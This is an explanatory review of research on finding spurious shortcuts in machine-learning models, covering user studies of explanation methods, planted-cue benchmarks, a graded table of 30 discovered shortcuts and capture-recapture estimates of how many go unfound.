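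Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious cues. Participants judged models that classify dog breeds, rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each one.

Some people saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

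| What participants saw | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, flawed model | Informed, sound model | Informed, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group of participants who hadn't been told about the shortcut conclusively rejected the flawed models. Participants who had been told rejected them only when they had concept scores, giving them a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations helped people detect a shortcut they didn't know about.

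Uninformed participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores apparently noticed something, because their median rating fell from 4 for sound models to 3 for flawed ones. Those who saw influential training pictures also gave flawed models a median rating of 3, but they gave sound models the same rating. With predictions alone, the median rating for flawed models was 4.

Knowing about possible cues may not have made people much better at telling the models apart. With concept scores, the gap between sound and flawed models was one point in both groups, and the informed participants gave both models lower ratings. With heatmaps, the medians were the same in both groups. However, medians on a five-point scale leave out much of the variation in ratings, and the informed participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed models higher than the sound ones.

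A rating is also an indirect measure of recognition, because a participant who had spotted the tag and one who merely found the heatmap confusing might both choose 3. In the wolf and husky experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues measured recognition more directly by asking the students how they thought the classifier worked.

Concept scores gave the best result. They cover only the concepts that someone supplies, so they are useful for testing a cue that a search has already found.

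Examining the training pictures that most influenced a prediction can make a flawed model look better. One common check measures the share of these pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture, on the assumption that a good model learns about each class from its own examples. When the test picture carried the planted cue, this share rose for flawed models, because the cue linked the picture to others in its class. A user who did not look for the cue could take the higher share as a sign that the model was sound.

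### A program that reads the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), asking whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a flawed or a sound model.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell flawed models from sound ones by their explanations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test used 100 flawed and 100 sound models for each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), all trained to recognise simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each type and was tested on the other 30 of each.

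The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error ℓ, measured in bits, would be

ℓ = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two sets of explanations are. If flawed and sound models produce identical explanations, D is 0 and the classifier is left with one full bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If the explanations never overlap, D is 1 and no uncertainty remains. Real classifiers weren't close enough to ideal for this to give reliable numbers, so the researchers used accuracy.

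| Explanation | Score on flat shapes | Score on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training pictures | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Most surprisingly, on the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier could identify flawed models at least 98 percent of the time even from heatmaps for pictures that came from unaffected classes and didn't contain the cue. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the flaw in these heatmaps. This fits the weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured between heatmaps from sound and flawed models, which differ in ways that people don't notice.

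Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier study's similarity scores. In one of their tests, a perfect heatmap for a known cue scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so the score barely distinguished them. But Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images score less than 0.00023 on their measure, so the two teams probably calculated similarity differently. The criticism doesn't affect the study of 200 people, which didn't use these scores.

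The result in the reply is narrower than the subtitle's claim that some explanations "May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". The classifier needed 70 flawed models with a particular planted cue before it could recognise others with the same cue. Someone checking a hospital's model has no such collection and would need to know the cue to build one. The classifier also detects only that a model is flawed, not what the flaw is. Its success shows that explanations contain usable information, but a person would still have to find and name the shortcut.

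### Planted words

For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether methods that highlight important words would highlight a planted shortcut. They used two collections of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and planted three kinds of cue:

- a single made-up word that gives away the label
- a made-up word that gives away the label only if another made-up word is also present
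- two made-up words whose order gives away the label

The researchers added examples containing the cue to the training data, making it 20 percent larger. To confirm that models learned the cue, they built test sets in which only the cue predicted the label. On these sets, models trained with the cue scored at least 99.7 percent, and models trained without it scored 50 percent. The researchers then measured how many of the planted words each method put at the top of its ranking.

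The results depended heavily on details that most users would leave at their default settings. For BERT, one of the simplest methods scores each word by the length of its gradient, which reflects how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, at least 99 percent of the words this method ranked highest were planted. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced this to between 34 and 46 percent. For the LSTM, an older type of network, the method based on gradient length found only about half of the planted words when the cue had two words.

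Bastings and colleagues think this explains why the method used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which averaged the gradient, recovered a planted word only 12 to 13 percent of the time. The same search with a different setting may therefore recover some cues that it appears to miss.

The researchers also counted how many of the top-ranked words a reader would have to read to see the whole cue. For BERT on toxic comments, the count was one or two with the better version of the gradient and between 43 and 74 with the averaged version. Few people would read that far, and those who did would also see dozens of irrelevant words.

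A method that succeeds on a simple cue may fail on a slightly more complicated one. Multiplying the gradient by the word's representation found the single planted word every time in the LSTM. When the cue needed a second word, the method's success rate fell to 35 percent on the longer film reviews.

No people took part in this study, so it tests whether a method surfaces the shortcut but not whether people recognise it. Bastings and colleagues doubt that readers could infer even a simple rule about word position from a dozen highlighted texts. Readers would also notice the made-up words more easily than natural cues, because a highlighted symbol that appears in no dictionary looks suspicious, while "cat" highlighted in a sentence about a cat does not.

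### Having a model write the description

In some searches from 2025 and 2026, including Ravuru and Srivastava's method and SAIA, a language model describes the cue, so no person has to recognise it, and the search then tests the description. This is a sensible response to Johnson and colleagues' results, because a description's fluency is no evidence that it is right.

Models also often describe cues wrongly. In He and colleagues' work on reward models, more than half of the trained explainer's descriptions failed the editing test. A person still has to decide whether a confirmed cue is a shortcut or a legitimate part of the task.

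Recent work with experts gives less information about how often people recognise the shortcut. In a 2026 study by Žigutytė and colleagues, pathologists named the features that changed in generated tissue images, but the study included no planted cue, so it could not measure what they might have missed.

### What planted answers can measure

Planting shortcuts in a model lets researchers count how many a search misses. They can't do this with an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its shortcuts. Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose called SpotCheck, which generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a model to detect whether each contains a square. It plants a weakness by mislabelling every training picture in some group, such as those with both a square and a circle.

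In SpotCheck, a slice matches a planted group if at least 80 percent of its pictures belong to the group. The group counts as found if its matching slices together cover at least 80 percent of it. Plumb and colleagues also planted groups in models trained on COCO photographs, where they lowered both thresholds to 50 percent. They tested PlaneSpot, Domino and two earlier algorithms, Spotlight and Barlow.

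| Algorithm | Planted groups found, simple shapes | Planted groups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88 percent | 48 percent |
| Spotlight | 79 percent | 14 percent |
| Domino | 64 percent | 38 percent |
| Barlow | 43 percent | 9 percent |

All four algorithms did much worse on photographs, even with the lower thresholds. They also found a smaller share of the groups when a model had several weaknesses, which matters because many earlier tests planted only one. These results are useful for choosing an algorithm, and obtaining them required knowing which weaknesses each model had.

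But the ranking doesn't predict how well people will interpret the output, since an algorithm can collect the right pictures without making clear what they have in common. PlaneSpot found more planted groups than Domino on both kinds of picture. In the Johnson study, however, people described Domino's slices correctly more often, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

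Planted weaknesses may also differ from natural shortcuts. SpotCheck's models learn from wrong labels and then fail on a correctly labelled test set, whereas a model that uses a natural shortcut does well on the ordinary test set, which is why people overlook the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues planted a tag that marked a whole class, but only about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC had the photographer's tag. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether planted weaknesses resemble natural ones.

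None of these benchmarks can measure novelty, because the experimenters write the list of answers before the search begins, so every success recovers something they already knew. The same is true of benchmarks that use natural groups people have already annotated, such as photographs labelled for background or X-rays labelled for chest drains. A high score shows that the search can find the kinds of cues on the list.

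The benchmark gives no credit for finding something that isn't on the list. On the simple shapes, Plumb and colleagues checked that the models were about 99 percent accurate outside the planted groups, so there was almost nothing else to find, and any other slice counted as a false discovery. On photographs, they couldn't calculate a false discovery rate because the models probably had natural weaknesses that nobody had recorded. An algorithm that found one would have gained nothing and could have lost points if the new slice displaced a planted one.

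Developers who choose a search's settings by benchmark score may make it less likely to find kinds of cues that the benchmark doesn't include. Plumb and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 20 models with planted weaknesses, which nobody can do for a model whose weaknesses are unknown. They also found that two settings of Spotlight had nearly the same average score but differed markedly in how well they found broad and narrow groups.

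Johnson and colleagues tested whatever descriptions people wrote rather than relying on the fixed list, so a description could count as correct even if nobody had thought of it before. Someone interested in novelty could then compare the correct descriptions with what people had suspected before the search.

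## Counting new finds against confirmed suspicions

Automated searches have found enough natural shortcuts, or likely ones, for a rough count, and the table below grades 30 of them. It leaves out planted cues, such as the backgrounds that Wang and colleagues recovered from Waterbirds, a benchmark whose makers deliberately tied each kind of bird to a background. It also leaves out failures with no identified cue, such as models mistaking beads for a leopard, and cues with no known link to the label, such as triple spaces.

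In the fourth column, "yes" means someone altered or isolated the cue and the model's output changed as expected, and "partly" means the evidence leaves other explanations open. "New instance" is the highest grade a find could receive. A longer search of the literature might show that some of these new instances are rediscoveries.

| Cue and class or dataset | What surfaced it | Who recognised it | Confirmed? | Grade |
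|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag, horse | Clustered heatmaps | Researchers who already knew of it | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Wooden hurdles, horse | Clustered heatmaps | Researchers | No | New instance |
| Plain border, aeroplane | Clustered heatmaps | Researchers who had added the border | Yes | New instance |
| Chinese characters, carton | Clustered heatmaps | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
| Feeder, hummingbird | Neural PCA | Two labellers | Yes | New instance |
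| Graffiti, freight car | Neural PCA | Two labellers | Yes | New instance |
| Eucalyptus, koala | Neural PCA | Two labellers | Yes | New instance |
| Water jet, fireboat | Neural PCA | Two labellers | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Skin colour, hair colour | Ranked neurons | Researchers | No | New instance |
| Suit and tie, "male" | Ranked neurons | Researchers | No | New instance |
| Written name, any object | Images generated for neurons | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
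| Side marker, COVID-19 | Heatmaps and generated scans | Researchers | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Shoulder position, COVID-19 | Heatmaps | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | Clustered internal features | Researchers who already knew of it | Partly | Rediscovery |
| Surrounding skin texture, melanoma | Generated pictures | Dermatologists | Partly | New instance |
| Header words, atheism | LIME | Researchers | Yes | Unsettled |
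| "Outdoors", "cat" and similar words, SNLI | Word statistics | Researchers | Partly | New instance |
| Negation words, SNLI | Word statistics | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
| Ratings, film reviews | Grammar | Researchers | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Film length, film reviews | Grammar | Researchers | No | New instance |
| Actors' names, film reviews | Grammar | Researchers | No | New instance |
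| Opposites, SNLI | Grammar | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
| Shared words and negation, MNLI | Language model's proposals | Language model | Yes | Rediscovery |
| "You", toxic comments | Language model's proposals | Language model | Yes | Unsettled |
| Exclamation marks, offensive tweets | Influential training examples | Researchers | Yes | New instance |
| Kitchen counter, microwave | AdaVision | Participants and researchers | Partly | New instance |
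| Flower, bee | Image generator and captions | Captioning model | Partly | New instance |
| Water cannon, fireboat | DASH | Researchers | Partly | Rediscovery |
| Invented details, reward model | Language model's proposals | Language model and researchers | Yes | Rediscovery |
| Repeating the user's details, reward model | RewardExplainer | Language model | Partly | New instance |

The table contains 20 new instances, eight rediscoveries, two unsettled cases and no new kinds. Six of the eight rediscoveries are marked as confirmed, but only ten of the 20 new instances are. So a third of the 30 cues are both new and confirmed.

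In a collection of face photographs labelled by gender and race, Wang and colleagues' search linked suits and ties to "male", pink to "female" and glasses to "Indian". The evidence is ranked pictures and heatmaps, so nobody yet knows whether adding a tie to a photograph would change the model's prediction.

### Why the count is not a rate

The table shows that automated searches sometimes find shortcuts nobody had reported. It can't show how often, because researchers chose which finds to publish and the table includes only some of those. Neural PCA alone flagged 322 components, and the table lists four of its finds.

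Suppose a search confirms 100 cues, 20 of them new. If the researchers publish ten examples and are four times as likely to pick any given new cue as any given known one, about half of the published examples will be new, although only 20 percent of the confirmed cues were. Friedman and colleagues are open about making this sort of choice. Their main text presents "the most interesting results" and leaves longer lists to an appendix. Researchers may also favor known cues, because recovering a famous shortcut is a convenient way to show that a method works.

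Longer lists of patterns tend to contain a larger share of known cues. Most of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava selected for MNLI were already known. They also searched RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences between answers that researchers use to test reward models. Across its six parts, the search mostly recovered previously reported cues, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals. In the part called Focus, nine of the top ten patterns concerned the answer's structure rather than particular words. In the part called Precise IF, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical tests.

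The count should include that empty result. Ravuru and Srivastava note that they can't tell whether the data had no surface cues or only cues that their method couldn't express. They didn't test a reward model on any of the six parts, so even the successful searches found only cues in the data, not shortcuts in a model.

### Three baselines

The rate also depends on what counts as already known. Researchers can compare a find with earlier automated searches, the published literature, or guesses people recorded beforehand.

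New finds are easiest to check against earlier automated searches, which often come with a list of what they found. Neuhaus and colleagues counted 46 of 100 classes for which Salient ImageNet had reported nothing. On Salient ImageNet's own network, neural PCA also picked out tree trunks for "lumbermill" and a white fence for "English foxhound", neither of which the earlier search's five neurons had captured. However, a person familiar with sawmills could have guessed the tree trunks without a search.

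This baseline makes searches look more original than they are, because it ignores earlier discoveries by people. The horse tag and the chest drains would both count as new, raising the number of new finds in the table from 20 to at least 22.

The literature is a stricter baseline because it includes finds by both people and programs, but it omits anything people knew and never published. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the horse tags had gone unnoticed until 2015. Whoever labelled the pictures may have seen the tags but not thought them worth mentioning.

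Recorded guesses would show whether the search found something the team wouldn't have thought of, which is what most people want to know. The count of new finds could be higher or lower than one based on the literature, because some unpublished cues are easy to guess and some published ones would be news to the team. Wang and colleagues argue that people can't anticipate the patterns a model will associate with each ImageNet class, because nobody can look through a million pictures at once. Recorded guesses would test that claim, since someone who knows birds could think of feeders as a cue for hummingbirds without seeing every hummingbird picture.

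Two earlier cases come close to using this baseline. The company team that tried AdaTest already had a checklist of what its members had thought to test. In the wolf and husky experiment, 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow or the background before they saw any explanations. That cue was planted, but their answers show why the number of people asked matters. If only one of these students had been asked, the chance that nobody would have named the cue was 56 percent; with five, it was about 4 percent. A report that nobody guessed a cue therefore needs to include how many people tried.

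Johnson and colleagues nearly compared human and automated lists of failures on the same model directly. They compared how often people were correct when they saw an algorithm's slices with how often others were correct when they saw random errors, but they did not examine whether the two groups had described the same failures. They published the pictures they matched to each description, so someone could still check this.

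The study also had a natural point for collecting guesses, after participants saw 40 random pictures of an object and before they saw any slices of it. Guesses written down then would have shown which failures they expected without the algorithm's help.

### Regrading the same cases

The two-question rule sorts cues by place and reason. A finer rule might treat cues as the same kind only if they share an everyday name, so that a border and a watermark would be different kinds. Only four of the 20 new instances obviously share a name with an earlier one: the characters on cartons (a watermark), the negation words, the actors' names and the flower. The other 16 would count as new kinds.

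A coarser rule might ignore the class and dataset and count a find as a rediscovery if anyone had already reported that kind of cue. All 20 new instances would then count as rediscoveries, as would the two unsettled cases.

| Rule | Rediscoveries | New instances | New kinds | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everyday name | 8 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Same place and same reason | 8 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Any earlier cue of the kind, for any class | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

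Every row has the same cues and evidence, yet someone promoting a method could say that more than half of these finds were new kinds of shortcut, while a critic could say that none was new.

Using finer categories also increases the number of finds. The film ratings that the grammar grouped together include letter grades in 33 reviews and written-out votes in 40, so the group could count as one rediscovery, or as one rediscovery and two new finds. He and colleagues prefer fine descriptions and say that their six mechanisms are more concrete than attributes such as length or confidence. That is a good reason to use them when writing edits. But when counting finds, we could put padding and neighbouring topics under length, and forceful wording and uncertainty ranges under confidence, which would leave four finds instead of six.

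### Estimating what two searches missed

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some twice. Suppose they catch 50 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 40 fish and find marks on ten. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, then probably about a quarter of all the fish do, so the lake holds about 200. In general,

total ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

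Salient ImageNet reported spurious features in 357 classes. Of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose from their own search, 54 were among them. Treating classes as fish gives

357 × 100 / 54 ≈ 661

By this estimate, about 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a spurious feature. If 54 percent of all 233 classes flagged by neural PCA were also on Salient ImageNet's list, the two searches together flagged about 464 classes and missed about 197. Even with no other source of error, the random draw of the 100 classes would leave a range of roughly 560 to 810 for the total.

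These figures are only an illustration, because the formula rests on assumptions that the two searches don't meet.

The formula requires the two searches to be independent, so that a class caught by one is neither more nor less likely to be caught by the other. But conspicuous features are easier for both searches to find, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose 800 classes have a spurious feature, conspicuous in half of them and faint in the other half. One search catches 70 percent of the conspicuous ones and 20 percent of the faint ones, or 360 classes. The other catches 50 and 10 percent, or 240 classes. If the searches are independent within each half, 148 classes turn up in both, and the formula gives 584 instead of 800.

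The estimate could also be too high. Salient ImageNet's ranking favours cues that appear in most pictures of a class, while neural PCA favours cues that appear in only some. If each search tends to find what the other misses, the overlap is too small, which inflates the estimate.

Neuhaus and colleagues didn't choose the 100 at random, and they acknowledge that the set could be biased towards features that only they had found. If Salient ImageNet had flagged all of the other 133 classes, the overlap would be 187 of 233 and the estimate would fall to 445. If it had flagged none of them, the estimate would rise to 1,540, which is more classes than ImageNet has.

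The estimate assumes a single definition of "spurious", but the two studies used different definitions and disagreed about whether shop fronts are a spurious cue for "barbershop". If ten of the 46 classes were like this one, the overlap would be 64 and the estimate would drop to about 558. That figure leaves out any other classes that a shared definition would add to the first list. Two searches can also flag the same class for different cues, so counting cues instead of classes would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

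The two groups also searched different networks, so a shortcut might have been present in one and absent from the other. For a cleaner estimate, researchers could run both methods on one network and give every candidate to the same labellers, without telling them which method had produced it. Even then, the estimate would cover only cues that at least one of these methods could detect.

### Known kinds and new instances

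A sceptic could argue that automated search mostly finds more examples of what people already know. Researchers knew by 2015 that classifiers use tags and backgrounds, and all 30 cues belong to documented kinds. On this view, another list of feeders and fences adds little to the understanding of shortcuts, and a developer could learn the general lesson from a few famous cases.

Finding specific instances of a known kind of shortcut is still useful, because developers have to fix the instances. A developer who knows only that classifiers rely on accompanying objects can't tell which object matters for "hummingbird", or whether it helps or hurts. Wang and colleagues found that networks do worse on some classes when those classes' own spurious cues are present, because the cues are more strongly associated with another class.

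Repairs based on particular instances have worked. When Neuhaus and colleagues used SpuFix to subtract the components they had labelled spurious, their robust network's average score on Spurious ImageNet rose from 0.630 to 0.763. For "bookshop", where the cue was a shop front, the score rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by 0.6 points. The benchmark somewhat favours the repair, because the researchers used the same components to select its photographs. But on ten photographs of feeders collected without using those components, the average probability of "hummingbird" fell from 0.57 to 0.13.

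A find can be useful even if it only confirms a known suspicion. On toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava balanced the training data using nine of their ten patterns, then retrained only BERT's output layer. Most of the patterns named groups that the dataset already recorded. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1 percent with groups that people had labelled by hand, so the search removed the need for that labelling. But the gain depended on the repair method. With a different method, the patterns from the search reached 66.0 percent, while patterns from a simple ranking of single words reached 69.3.

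The reply holds only for confirmed instances. Correcting for the film-review patterns that BERT didn't rely on left its accuracy essentially unchanged, at 91.9 percent compared with 92.1. A developer who checks a long list of unconfirmed instances may therefore find nothing to fix.

### A record that would make the rate measurable

A team could measure how often its own search finds something new if it kept the following records.

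| Record | What to include | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prior list | Dated guesses for each class, who made them and how long they took, plus cues from the literature | Deciding afterwards what was obvious |
| Inputs | The model, the data, any concepts or examples given to the search, and its settings | Counting a supplied cue as a discovery |
| Candidates | Everything the search showed to people, in its original order | Publishing only striking finds |
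| Descriptions | What each reader wrote, including "nothing recognisable" | Crediting the search with a reader's knowledge, or hiding disagreement |
| Confirmations | Every test, with the size of the effect, including tests that failed or couldn't be run | Treating a plausible cue as a shortcut |
| Grades | The rule for dividing kinds, fixed beforehand and applied by someone outside the team | Choosing the division that suits the result |

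Some researchers already keep parts of this record. Wang and colleagues put all 5,000 of their class and neuron pairs on a website, including those that people judged to be part of the object. Johnson and colleagues accounted for every description, including those that were incorrect or that they couldn't test. Ravuru and Srivastava reported how many candidates survived each stage, and released the annotation sheets from their check of 100 edits.

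The list of prior guesses also needs testing, because a team that tests only the cues the search surfaced won't learn which correct guesses the search missed. Suppose tests confirm eight of the guessed cues and ten of the cues from the search, with five on both lists. Half of the search's confirmed finds are new to the team, and the search missed three shortcuts that people had guessed. The capture-recapture formula used to estimate fish populations gives a total of 8 × 10 / 5 = 16 shortcuts, which suggests that about three are on neither list. That total is probably too low, because obvious cues tend to appear on both lists.

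A team that wants its search to look good could still write a short, lazy list of guesses. Paying outsiders for each guess that a test confirms would give them a reason to think harder, and a limit on the number of guesses would stop them from naming every object they can think of.
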